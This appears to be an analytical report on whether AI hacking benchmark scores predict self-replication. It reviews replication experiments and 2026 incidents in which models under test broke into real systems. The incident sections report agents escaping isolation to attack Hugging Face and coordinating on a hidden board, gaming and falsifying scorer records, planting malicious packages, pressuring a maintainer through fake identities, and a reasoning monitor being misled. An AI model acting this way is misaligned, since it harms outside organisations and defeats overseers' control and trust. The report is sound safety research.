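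The later study used newer models and had them work by themselves instead of advising a person. A chatbot's user has to understand the advice, carry it out correctly and describe what went wrong, whereas an agent can observe the error directly and try again. In the earlier study, half of the people with AI access also had requests refused, and 40% of those people needed at least three more messages to get an answer.

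Sperisen and colleagues do not separate the effects of these changes, but the university trial gives some idea of how much the second one matters. Participants in the uplift trial could consult GPT-5, among other models. In the university trial, GPT-5 running inside ARTEMIS outscored half of the professionals. Its score depended heavily on the software around it, falling from 53 points in ARTEMIS to 39 in OpenAI's Codex and 19 in a simpler agent called CyAgent. Autonomy and good scaffolding probably explain a large part of the gap between the RAND results, although the university trial used different targets and people. Running GPT-5 as an agent on the RAND challenges would show whether they do.

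The second RAND study is more relevant for predicting replication. An AI that copies itself has no human user who might misunderstand its advice, so the disappointing results of people using chatbots in 2025 give little reason to expect autonomous agents to fail.

### What else moves the price

The price of a successful run can fall because the model has become more reliable or because the company that sells it has cut its token prices. AI companies may cut token prices to win customers or raise them when chips are short, and neither changes what a model can do. Irregular removed this effect from its FrontierCyber comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol by assuming the same price per token for both. Astra's successful runs were still substantially cheaper, so the newer model needed less computing for each success. Others can make the same kind of comparison when testers publish token counts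 alongside prices.

If a wave of AI-assisted attacks increases demand for human penetration testers, their fees will rise and AI will look cheaper by comparison, even if no model has improved. Most customers also couldn't buy the $168 Zero Energy result, because that is the price with safeguards off, and Thesis9 reports that OpenAI limits the more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra to approved security users.

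False positives raise the true cost of AI penetration testing, but only when someone has to identify them. A benchmark with flags checks each success automatically at almost no cost. In a case from Wiz Research and Irregular, an agent investigated a real security incident for about an hour and found nothing, while a person who searched more widely found the cause in about five minutes. The agent had started from partial results that people gave it and never looked beyond them. Multiplying a benchmark price by the number of targets in a real network would not account for failures like this one.

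Even with these distortions removed, price is of limited use as an early warning when targets are very easy or very hard. On easy targets, it was already low for models from three different companies in 2025, so a warning based on price would have flagged all of them. On the hardest targets, there was no price to observe until a model had succeeded. Price is most informative between these extremes, where models succeed some of the time and a fall in cost shows that they are becoming more reliable.

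Human time per confirmed success would be a better measure of autonomy than money. The Astra models worked on Zero Energy for many hours without help, but in the second RAND study people still had to step in when a process hung. That is a trivial chore in a $20 security test, but an agent that cannot restart its own stalled programs will not keep copies of itself running for long. AISI and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre both found that checking took up much of their experts' time, yet their case studies report the token bill and not the hours.

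## Experiments that measured hacking and replication in the same models

Cyber ranges and penetration tests end when the attack ends, so they cannot show whether the models that hack best are also the best at copying themselves. Few researchers have tested both skills in the same models, and their results depend heavily on which part of the task they made easy.

### RepliBench

RepliBench covers the widest range of replication skills. Its 20 task families cover the four abilities that AISI considers necessary. In one family, an agent has to set up a working copy of itself on another machine, and the copy then has to do the same.

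AISI tested seven models in 2025 and scored them by pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, but on only nine when AISI used the hardest variants.

This measure is generous. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

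pass@10 = 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A model that succeeds in only about 6.7% of attempts, or one in 15, has a pass@10 of 50%. This measure suits testers who want to avoid overlooking an ability. But an agent with a 6.7% chance of completing each of four successive steps would complete all four about once in 50,000 attempts. AISI accordingly does not treat success on RepliBench as proof that a model can replicate.

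The models of 2025 failed to get past the more realistic protections around weights, and getting past them is largely a hacking problem. But even with perfect hacking skill, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have failed the identity check and struggled to set up lasting copies.

Replication scores rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025, but this figure is based on only 11 of the 20 task families. AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of real-world actions, and in December 2025 it judged that models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory. The five best models were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running.

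Scores on AISI's hacking tests rose over much the same period, but so did most other scores, so the shared rise is weak evidence that one skill predicts the other. AISI does not appear to have published RepliBench scores for newer models, including Mythos Preview and the Astra models, whose hacking results make them the most interesting cases.

### Breaking in and then copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined hacking and replication in a single task. An agent started on one machine and had to break into another, which ran a website with one planted flaw. It then had to install a model there and get it running. The researchers recorded eight milestones and counted a replication as successful only if the new copy answered queries. They made more than 1,000 runs across all their experiments.

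The four Qwen models are open-weight, so they could copy themselves. The Claude and GPT models, which had no access to their own weights, installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The table covers the first target and leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Runs | Full control of the target | Working copy | Working copies as a share of runs with full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
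| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 96% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 94% | 33% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% | 57% |

Opus 4 produced only two working copies in 36 runs. Better hacking could not have helped, because the model already took full control every time. Qwen3.6-27B gained control in just over half of its runs but produced copies six times as often as Opus 4.

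Across the ten models, the correlation between the two rates is only about 0.19 (95% confidence interval roughly −0.5 to 0.7). Hacking skill could still matter. Six of the models gained control in more than 90% of their runs, so the break-in was too easy to tell them apart, and a harder target might have produced a stronger correlation.

The milestones show where the runs failed. Opus 4 nearly always found the model's files but transferred them to the target in only eight runs. Opus 4.5 transferred them in 32 of its 37 runs and started the model in 26, but only six of those copies responded. Opus 4.6 completed every stage in most of its runs. The Claude models made much progress towards replication in these nine months, while their hacking score stayed at or near the maximum.

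Some failures had little to do with skill. With the Qwen models, Air and colleagues used one agent for the break-in and another for the installation, and many runs failed at the handover. They attribute most of the later failures to agents that ran out of time or exceeded the amount of text they could process at once. The Qwen models' copy rates therefore probably underestimate what they could do with better software around them.

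Qwen3.5-122B-A10B also attacked two further sets of targets, each time from a machine that a successful agent had set up. Its rate of full control rose from 64% on the first target to 94% and then 96%, but its rate of working copies fell from 19% to 9% and then 6%. If breaking in had been the main obstacle to replication, both rates should have risen. One agent's untidy installation may have made the next agent's work harder, or the steps after the break-in may have been more difficult on the later targets.

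Multiplying those three copy rates gives a chance of about one in 900 that three successive attempts all succeed. Air and colleagues did achieve such a chain with Qwen3.6-27B, which has a higher success rate. In 2 hours and 41 minutes, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India, with no human help after the start. They then stopped the experiment. This showed that a copy can make further copies, but at a success rate of 6%, each copy would need about 16 attempts to produce one successor on average.

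### Hits and false alarms

These results allow a test of hacking skill as a warning sign. Suppose a model triggers the warning if it gains full control in at least half of its runs, and the warning is meant to predict whether the model makes a working copy of itself in at least 10% of runs.

The alarm goes off for nine of the ten models, all except Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Six models reach the 10% mark, and the alarm goes off for all six, so its sensitivity is 100%. It also goes off for three of the four models that fall short (Opus 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1), so its specificity is only 25%.

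Six of the nine alarms (67%) are correct, but 60% of all the models reach the replication mark. An alarm therefore raises a model's estimated chance of replicating only from 60% to 67%. The absence of an alarm might be more informative, since the one model below the threshold never produced a copy, but a single model is weak evidence.

The cut-offs are arbitrary, so it is worth seeing what happens when they change.

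| Alarm | Event | Models with the event that the alarm catches | Other models that set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full control in 50% of runs | Working copy in 10% | 6 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Full control in 90% of runs | Working copy in 10% | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 |
| Full control in 50% of runs | Working copy in 30% | 3 of 3 | 6 of 7 |
| Full control in 50% of runs | Working copy in 50% | 1 of 1 | 8 of 9 |
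| Full control in 50% of runs, counting refusals as failures | Working copy in 10%, counting refusals as failures | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Model files copied to the target in 50% of runs | Working copy in 10% | 4 of 6 | 0 of 4 |

Raising the hacking threshold to 90% makes the warning sign worse, because it then misses all three of the Qwen models that can replicate and still flags the same three models that can't.

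GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 of 124. Counting these refusals as failures makes the warning sign useless, because it then appears equally often for dangerous and harmless models. Refusals should be left out here because the forecast is about capability.

The last row uses an early stage of replication, copying the files, as the alarm instead of hacking. It misses two of the Qwen models but produces no false alarms. Copying the files and gaining control are both necessary steps towards a working copy, so each was bound to have some connection with replication. I also chose the copying milestone after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favour. Still, partial progress on replication seems to have been more informative than complete success at hacking.

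All of these figures are uncertain because they come from only ten models. The models are also not independent, since they come from only three developers. Even if they were, the 95% confidence interval for the original alarm's sensitivity would extend down to 54%, and the interval for its specificity would run from about 1% to 81%. It is also uncertain which models belong on which side of the 10% line. Opus 4's true copy rate could plausibly be as high as 18%, and that of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as low as 5%, so each could easily belong on the other side.

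A harder hacking test might avoid the false alarms that the easy test gave, but it can also miss models that replicate well. Two of the ten models were also tested on ExploitGym, where GPT-5.4 did better than Opus 4.6 but neither solved as many as 10% of the tasks. A warning threshold of 10% would therefore not have flagged either model, even though Opus 4.6 was the best replicator in Palisade's experiment, producing working copies in 81% of its runs. ExploitGym requires far more difficult exploits than Palisade's targets did, and a model doesn't need that level of skill to replicate if it can find machines with simple flaws.

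### How early the warning came

In the Claude line, hacking success reached its maximum about nine months before replication success came close to its maximum. Opus 4, from May 2025, already gained control in every run, but the first model with a high copy rate was Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Opus 4.5 reached a copy rate of at least 10% in November 2025, so the warning time is six months if that is the threshold.

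The lead of hacking over replication was different in the other model families. GPT-5 gained control in 96% of its runs in August 2025, and GPT-5.4 passed the 10% threshold for copies seven months later. The Qwen models with 35 billion parameters showed no lead, since version 3.5 fell below both thresholds and version 3.6 passed both.

Much of the six- or seven-month lead may come from the design of the experiment, which would make it less dependable as a warning. Air and colleagues paired an easy break-in with a fairly demanding installation, so models were likely to succeed at hacking first. The order might have been different with a hardened target and a simple installation. The true lead could also be longer than nine months, since Opus 4 was the oldest Claude model in the experiment and an earlier one might have broken in just as reliably.

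A warning triggered by hacking scores in May 2025 would also have stayed on afterward, because every later Claude and GPT model in the experiment gained control in more than 90% of runs. Nobody could have used the hacking score to tell whether replication was one release away or five. The warning would have justified starting to test for replication, but evaluators would then have needed those tests to judge how close models were to replicating.

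### What the experimenters supplied

Air and colleagues acknowledge that their task was much easier than replication in the wild. Each target had a single, simple flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have, such as intrusion detection. After the first break-in, the agent could easily gain full control, whereas a real attacker would usually need further steps. The agent also knew the name of its target, and the target had the expensive chips and disk space needed to run the model.

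They think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that an agent can reach, break into and use to run a large model. Neither rate in the table measures how hard such machines are to find. If suitable machines are rare, even Opus 4.6's success rate would overstate the danger, and the hacking alarm would produce more false alarms than it did in the experiment.

The results for Claude and GPT need extra caution because those models installed another model's weights. When Opus 4.6 succeeds, the copy is a Qwen model, which would continue replicating at Qwen's success rate of 19% rather than Opus 4.6's 81%. To copy itself, Opus 4.6 would first have to take its own weights from Anthropic's servers, which would be a much harder break-in than any in the experiment. Hacking skill might well be the bottleneck for a closed model, even though it was not in this experiment.

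The rates may also be too low, because Air and colleagues used general-purpose agent software and did not train any model for the task. Someone who wanted a self-replicating agent could put more effort into the software and the training.

### Replication with access supplied

An earlier study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested replication without hacking. The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, gave agents the credentials for a second machine and asked them to create a running copy of themselves there. Eleven of the 32 models tested succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The two best succeeded in 70% of attempts, and a model with only about 14 billion parameters succeeded in 30%.

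OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported around the same time that their models could do few of the key tasks in replication. Pan and colleagues used models that ranked well below those companies' best, and concluded that the companies had failed to bring out their models' full abilities. That may partly explain the different results, but the Fudan task was also simple in some respects. Both machines were simulated on the same physical server, and the files to be copied included a program for starting the model. A copy that answered a greeting counted as a success, whereas RepliBench also tests whether an agent can keep access to its machines.

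Qwen2.5-32B, from September 2024, was one of the best performers at 70%, compared with 30% for the newer and larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B after it gained control in Palisade's experiment. Having to break in first may have left the agent with less time and attention for the installation. But the two teams used different software, machines and time limits, and neither ran the same task both with and without a break-in, so the cause is uncertain.

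The dates fit poorly with the idea that hacking skill develops before the ability to replicate. Pan and colleagues conclude that some models may have been able to replicate as early as June 2024. Earlier that year, the best models in AISI's tests completed just over 10% of apprentice-level cyber tasks. If access is available, models may therefore have been capable of a simple form of replication while they were still poor hackers. This matters for escape from a developer's own systems, where an agent may already have permission to use other machines.

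Pan and colleagues also compared the models' rates of successful replication with their scores on LiveBench, a test of general abilities such as language, mathematics and coding. The correlation with the average LiveBench score was 0.69, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.46 to 0.84 if the models are treated as independent. The correlations for coding alone (0.70) and language alone (0.71) were almost the same. General ability therefore predicted replication quite well in a task that involved no hacking, which fits the argument from shared skills.

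The correlation of 0.19 in Palisade's results looks low beside the Fudan result, but the comparison puts hacking at a disadvantage. Pan and colleagues included many weak models, which makes a correlation easier to see, and most of Palisade's hacking scores were near the maximum. The Fudan result still provides a standard to beat. A hacking score is worth adding to a warning system only if it predicts replication better than an ordinary test of general ability that developers already run.

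### An experiment in which hacking was the bottleneck

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, found almost the opposite of what Palisade did. They built a worm driven by an open-weight model small enough to run on a single chip and released it in an isolated network of 33 machines. They deliberately gave it no means of hiding and withheld the details needed to rebuild it. In 15 week-long runs, the worm gained high-level control of 23.1 machines on average and started copies of itself on 20.4.

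Attempts to exploit a machine succeeded 44% of the time, and the worm started a copy after 88% of successful exploits. An attempt therefore had about a 39% chance of ending in a copy. Perfect hacking would have raised that chance to 88%, but perfect copying only to 44%.

Hacking was the bottleneck partly because Guan and colleagues had made copying easier. Their agents kept making mistakes when they installed copies by themselves, so the team gave them ready-made tools. Most copies also didn't need their own model, because they could use one already running elsewhere in the network. A separate test came closer to full autonomous replication by requiring the agents to set up the model as well. The success rate fell to 69%, but hacking was still the bottleneck.

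The break-ins were also harder than Palisade's. The network contained several types of machine with different flaws, including three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. In most failed exploits, the agent found the right flaw and a suitable approach but made errors in carrying it out. More skilful models should make fewer such errors, so a hacking score would probably have been a good predictor of how well different models spread in this network.

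The worm made up for some of its mistakes by trying again. If each attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, three attempts per machine would break into 82% of the machines. After a week of repeated attempts, the worm controlled only 70%, so some machines must have been much harder for it than others. A success rate per attempt can therefore understate what an agent can achieve by retrying, but calculating the effect of retries as if all targets were equally hard overstates it. Every machine in the network had at least one flaw, and none had security software, which would have given defenders a chance to stop the repeated attempts.

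Palisade's experiment and this one are consistent. Whichever part of the task the researchers simplify, the other part limits the result. A hacking score predicts replication well when break-ins are difficult and installation is easy, and poorly when the reverse is true. As agents become more reliable at installing models, the real world may come to resemble the network that Guan and colleagues built.

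### Small models and cheap devices

*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic in which a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, could complete the whole sequence in a simplified test, as could stronger models.

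The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *Claude团队又搞事* (2026) that GLM-5.2 spread to all eight devices in an isolated network in four of five runs, and to seven in the other. As in Palisade's Claude runs, the agent installed a different, much smaller model, not a copy of itself. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that Anthropic had removed some security steps, so the result is much better evidence about installation than about hacking.

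GLM-5.1, an earlier version, exploited almost none of the flaws in ExploitGym. GLM-5.2 may be a better hacker, but if its score is even roughly similar, a warning system based on ExploitGym would not have flagged a model that can spread through a poorly protected network.

Zhou and Freeman also question whether replication needs the expensive chips that Palisade supplied. They are concerned about cheap internet-connected devices, which are numerous and often badly secured, though slow. 量子位 reports that the researchers linked 15 television boxes to run a model with 26 billion parameters, and that it produced 0.39 tokens per second. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, which would take almost six years at that speed, or somewhat less because models read faster than they write. Testers measure hacking skill on fast servers, so even an accurate score would overstate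 what a copy could do on such slow hardware.

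## The 2026 incidents in which models under test reached real systems

In the replication experiments, researchers told each model to break in or copy itself. During 2026, however, several models under test attacked real organisations that nobody had asked them to attack. Like a case report in medicine, each incident proves that such an attack can happen and gives clues about the cause, but is weak evidence of how often it will happen again.

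| Case | Models involved | Internet access | Records examined | Outcome | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | An unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocked, but the isolation failed | About 1,300 transcripts read by outsiders | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research |
| Anthropic, from January | Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5, a research model and an early Claude Opus 4.6 | Open by mistake | 141,006 test runs, then about 481 million transcripts | Models entered real systems in seven runs | Anthropic, with a METR review agreed |
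| AISI, July | Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Allowed on purpose | 122 test runs | 19 unsanctioned actions in ten runs | AISI, with a METR review planned |

All three cases arose in hacking tests with the misuse filters off.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on the ExploitGym benchmark. It had trained the research model, which was about as large as Sol, to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but the isolation failed on 8 July 2026. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find material relevant to their tasks. OpenAI found that the agents had run their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single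 machine to administrator access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its own agents were responsible, making the link only on 20 July, after a security alert about separate activity inside its network.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But they found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. The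 agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but they wanted to help the other agents and thought the results would be useful to all of them. A test of one agent working alone would not have revealed this readiness to join.

OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators, conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, because many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. They may often have been right, since according to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. On either account, the agents were trying to get a passing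 score, and there is no sign that they were seeking freedom or survival.

The outside investigation had several limits. It focused on 7 to 13 July and left out the earlier episodes in training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact the published findings, although the investigators say they marked any redaction important to their conclusions. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, and they describe those agents as often unreliable.

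About 7% of the transcripts contained small passages that the agents had falsified, apparently to deceive the automated scorer and not human readers. OpenAI reports that no attempt at falsification affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, so the two accounts may refer to different records. The counts of agents and messages are therefore estimates, but the main finding, that hundreds of agents joined an attack on another company, doesn't depend on exact counts.

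The most useful warnings came from smaller events in the same environment. On 8 May, two months before the escape, an agent in training could not open the files it needed for a spreadsheet task, so it tried to break through to the internet and failed. By 26 May, other agents had succeeded in reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to suspicious activity by agents taking ExploitGym, but the staff decided the test did not need to stop. After further trouble, OpenAI took the affected service offline on 5 July, then resumed hacking tests on 7 July, one day before the escape began. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. The signals were more specific than any hacking score because they showed agents attempting the same kind of break-out from the same environment.

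Training had also encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI's later review found that the research model's agents increasingly probed parts of their environment unrelated to the task, and were sometimes rewarded for it. Hacking tests before and after that training would have measured any gain in skill but missed the increase in probing.

### Anthropic's seven runs

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents across six of 141,006 test runs. In each, Anthropic had asked Claude to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target, in an environment that Irregular had built. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open, so the models could reach real systems without breaking out of anything.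 They entered those systems by basic means such as guessing weak passwords.

Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after it could not abort its task. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity. The four incidents included seven runs, in each of which a single model worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

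Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't measure how likely a model with an open connection is to attack a real organisation. The 141,006 runs include every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and in many of them the model may have had a solvable task and no reason to look elsewhere. The rate among runs in which the model was stuck and could reach the internet is more relevant, and it might be far higher.

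The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it had reached a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the company had the same name as the fictional target, and went on to reach a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed the package within about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it decided that it was in a simulation and never reconsidered. The research model broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets, and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

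In July, Anthropic interpreted the incidents mainly as operational failures in which the models believed real systems were simulated. It cautiously noted that the newest of the three models was the one that had stopped. In its later assessment, Anthropic withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed, and the comparison between the models looked much less reassuring.

For that assessment, Anthropic re-ran the models from chosen points in the transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 hardly changed its behaviour when given clearer evidence that the internet was real, and stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. The research model continued its attack in most of the re-runs, so its original decision to stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7, which had looked worst in July, attacked much less often once the researchers added clues that nobody had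 authorised the attack.

A model's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to what it would do. They can also mislead automated oversight. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning, and the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that no real systems were at risk.

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, with a task that had no solution within the stated limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of what the models would do on the real internet. The difference between the figures is more informative because all three models faced the same set-up.

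### AISI's test with an open connection

AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took against real people and organisations, in ten of 122 runs. This was not an escape, because AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and none of them tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems.

The most serious incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent, running on Mythos 5, created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

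AISI tested seven models, so its figures allow a rough comparison. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the actions, both in a single run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 21% for Mythos 5 probably overstates how often it would start such an attack on its own. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and reused the accounts and files it left behind. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to this one chain of activity. The zero for the other five models is also weak evidence that their rate is lower than Sol's. Even at Sol's 3% rate, 44 runs would produce no incident about 28% of the time.

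### What turned skill into an attack

The three cases required very different amounts of hacking skill. OpenAI's agents had to exploit previously unknown flaws to get past a real barrier. Anthropic's models faced no barrier, and basic techniques were enough. AISI's agents had permission to use the internet, and their most serious attempt relied on deceiving people. A model's hacking skill mattered less to whether it could reach a real system when containment was weaker.

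Blocked tasks are a more consistent feature. Many of OpenAI's agents had impossible tasks. Two of Anthropic's models had trouble reaching their fictional targets before they turned to real ones. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear impossible within the rules, although AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed. Koyalwar saw a similar pattern on his test websites, where agents left the target most often when the task was impossible. The common cause seems to be that developers have trained models to keep working on a task, and that these models prioritised finishing it over staying within the limits of the exercise.

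AISI tested this more directly in September, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes scenarios in which other language models simulated the whole environment, so no action could reach a real system. AISI turned off the model's misuse filters, asked it only to complete a cybersecurity evaluation, and recorded whether it attacked software projects outside the task.

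In *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a full attack in 6.3% of runs, compared with 29.2% for Astra. GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. These results appear to fit the idea that better hackers are more dangerous, although the difference between Sol and Astra may reflect skill as well as inclination, because AISI counted completed attacks and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts.

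A second comparison avoids this problem by using the same model throughout. AISI took the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 52% of runs (26 of 50) to 8% (4 of 49). Astra was just as good at hacking in both conditions, so a hacking score could not have predicted the change. Astra often asked for permission before attacking. It then received an automated message to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval even after noting that no person had written it.

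The two models ranked in the opposite order in OpenAI's own test on hard ExploitGym tasks, where Astra never attacked systems outside its assignment. OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. The two tests tempt models into different kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's closely resembles the July incident, which the company had studied in detail before releasing Astra, so Astra's training may have addressed that behaviour better than attacks on outside software projects. Another possibility, which AISI itself raises, is that Astra recognised AISI's test as a simulation and acted more freely because nothing was at stake.

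Propensity therefore changes with the instructions, the temptation and what appears real to the model. OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the rate at which a model attacked out-of-scope infrastructure more than 100-fold. Few changes in hacking skill could affect the risk as much.

### What the models had scored

If hacking scores are a good warning sign, the models involved in these incidents should have had high scores, but only some did.

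| Model | A hacking result | Unsanctioned activity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 of 898 ExploitGym tasks, and none with standard defences on | Broke into a real company in four runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every Zero Energy run | Minor part in the Hugging Face attack, and 1 of 35 AISI runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% on CyberGym | Attacked real systems in Anthropic's tests, and in 9 of 43 AISI runs |
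| GPT-6 Astra | Solved Zero Energy in all 11 finished runs | Full attack in 29.2% of AISI's simulations |

Opus 4.7 is the clearest example of a model that a warning based on difficult exploits would have missed. It would have looked nearly harmless by that measure, yet it broke into a real company's systems because the connection was open and the company's defences were weak. An easier test like Palisade's would probably have flagged it, but such a test flags nearly every recent model.

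OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical, its top danger level. Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that Astra was the first model to reach that level. Sol later failed every Zero Energy run. Nobody had that result in July, but it suggests that a test of this kind would have given false reassurance about a model that was soon to take part in an escape.

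The strongest objection is that the research model, not Sol, was responsible for most of the activity, including the main break-in to Hugging Face. One Sol agent repeated an attack that a different agent had already worked out and ran commands on another machine, but its attempts to gain wider access failed. Other Sol agents read small amounts of protected data. The incident is therefore weak evidence that Sol could have escaped alone. Outsiders would need the research model's hacking scores to judge whether a test would have flagged that model.

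Sol scored high on most of Irregular's smaller tasks, so it was not a poor hacker. Whether evaluators would have seen a warning sign depended on which test they chose. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, AI safety experts took the July escape as evidence, which the earlier rating had not provided, that OpenAI's models had reached the Critical level.

Even if Sol had been the main driver, there are good reasons why a model might fail on a range and still escape. Zero Energy requires complete control of one section of a hardened network, whereas an escape requires only one way out. The number of attempts also matters. If each agent has an independent chance *p* of finding a way out, the chance that at least one of *n* agents finds it is

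P(at least one escape) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is one in 10,000, a range test with 12 runs has about a 0.1% chance of recording even one success. But if a developer launches 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one escapes is about 86%. OpenAI's agents also shared what they learned, so a single success could help all the others. AISI's ranges test one agent at a time, and their scores don't account for this.

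### Whether any model copied itself

Nothing in these accounts suggests that a model copied its own weights. Anthropic says that Claude did not exfiltrate itself in any of the three incidents it reported in July. OpenAI's agents took only credentials, code and data from Hugging Face. None of the main behaviours AISI describes involved weights.

The agents showed some of the four abilities that RepliBench treats as necessary for replication. OpenAI's agents gained control of many outside machines, although there is no sign that they used them to run a model. They also set up ways to keep sending commands to those machines, a step towards keeping control of them. Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an account, so it tried to obtain money by using other people's payment credentials and finding cryptocurrency. Both attempts failed, but it then opened an account without the phone number, so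 the money and identity checks that had stopped earlier models in RepliBench only delayed it.

The break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure came closest to the kind of access that could expose a closed model's weights. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of a cluster in the company's research environment. OpenAI did not mention access to weights in its account of the break-in, but stealing them would require a model to do something similar.

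There is also little sign that the agents tried to survive. Some of OpenAI's agents agreed to experiments that could ruin their own tasks, and in several cases they crashed or ended their own runs to gather information for the others. Many runs ended on 12 July, including those of the attack's main coordinators, and activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all use and training of the research model and was moving its weights to restricted storage. It could do this because the model still ran on OpenAI's own servers.

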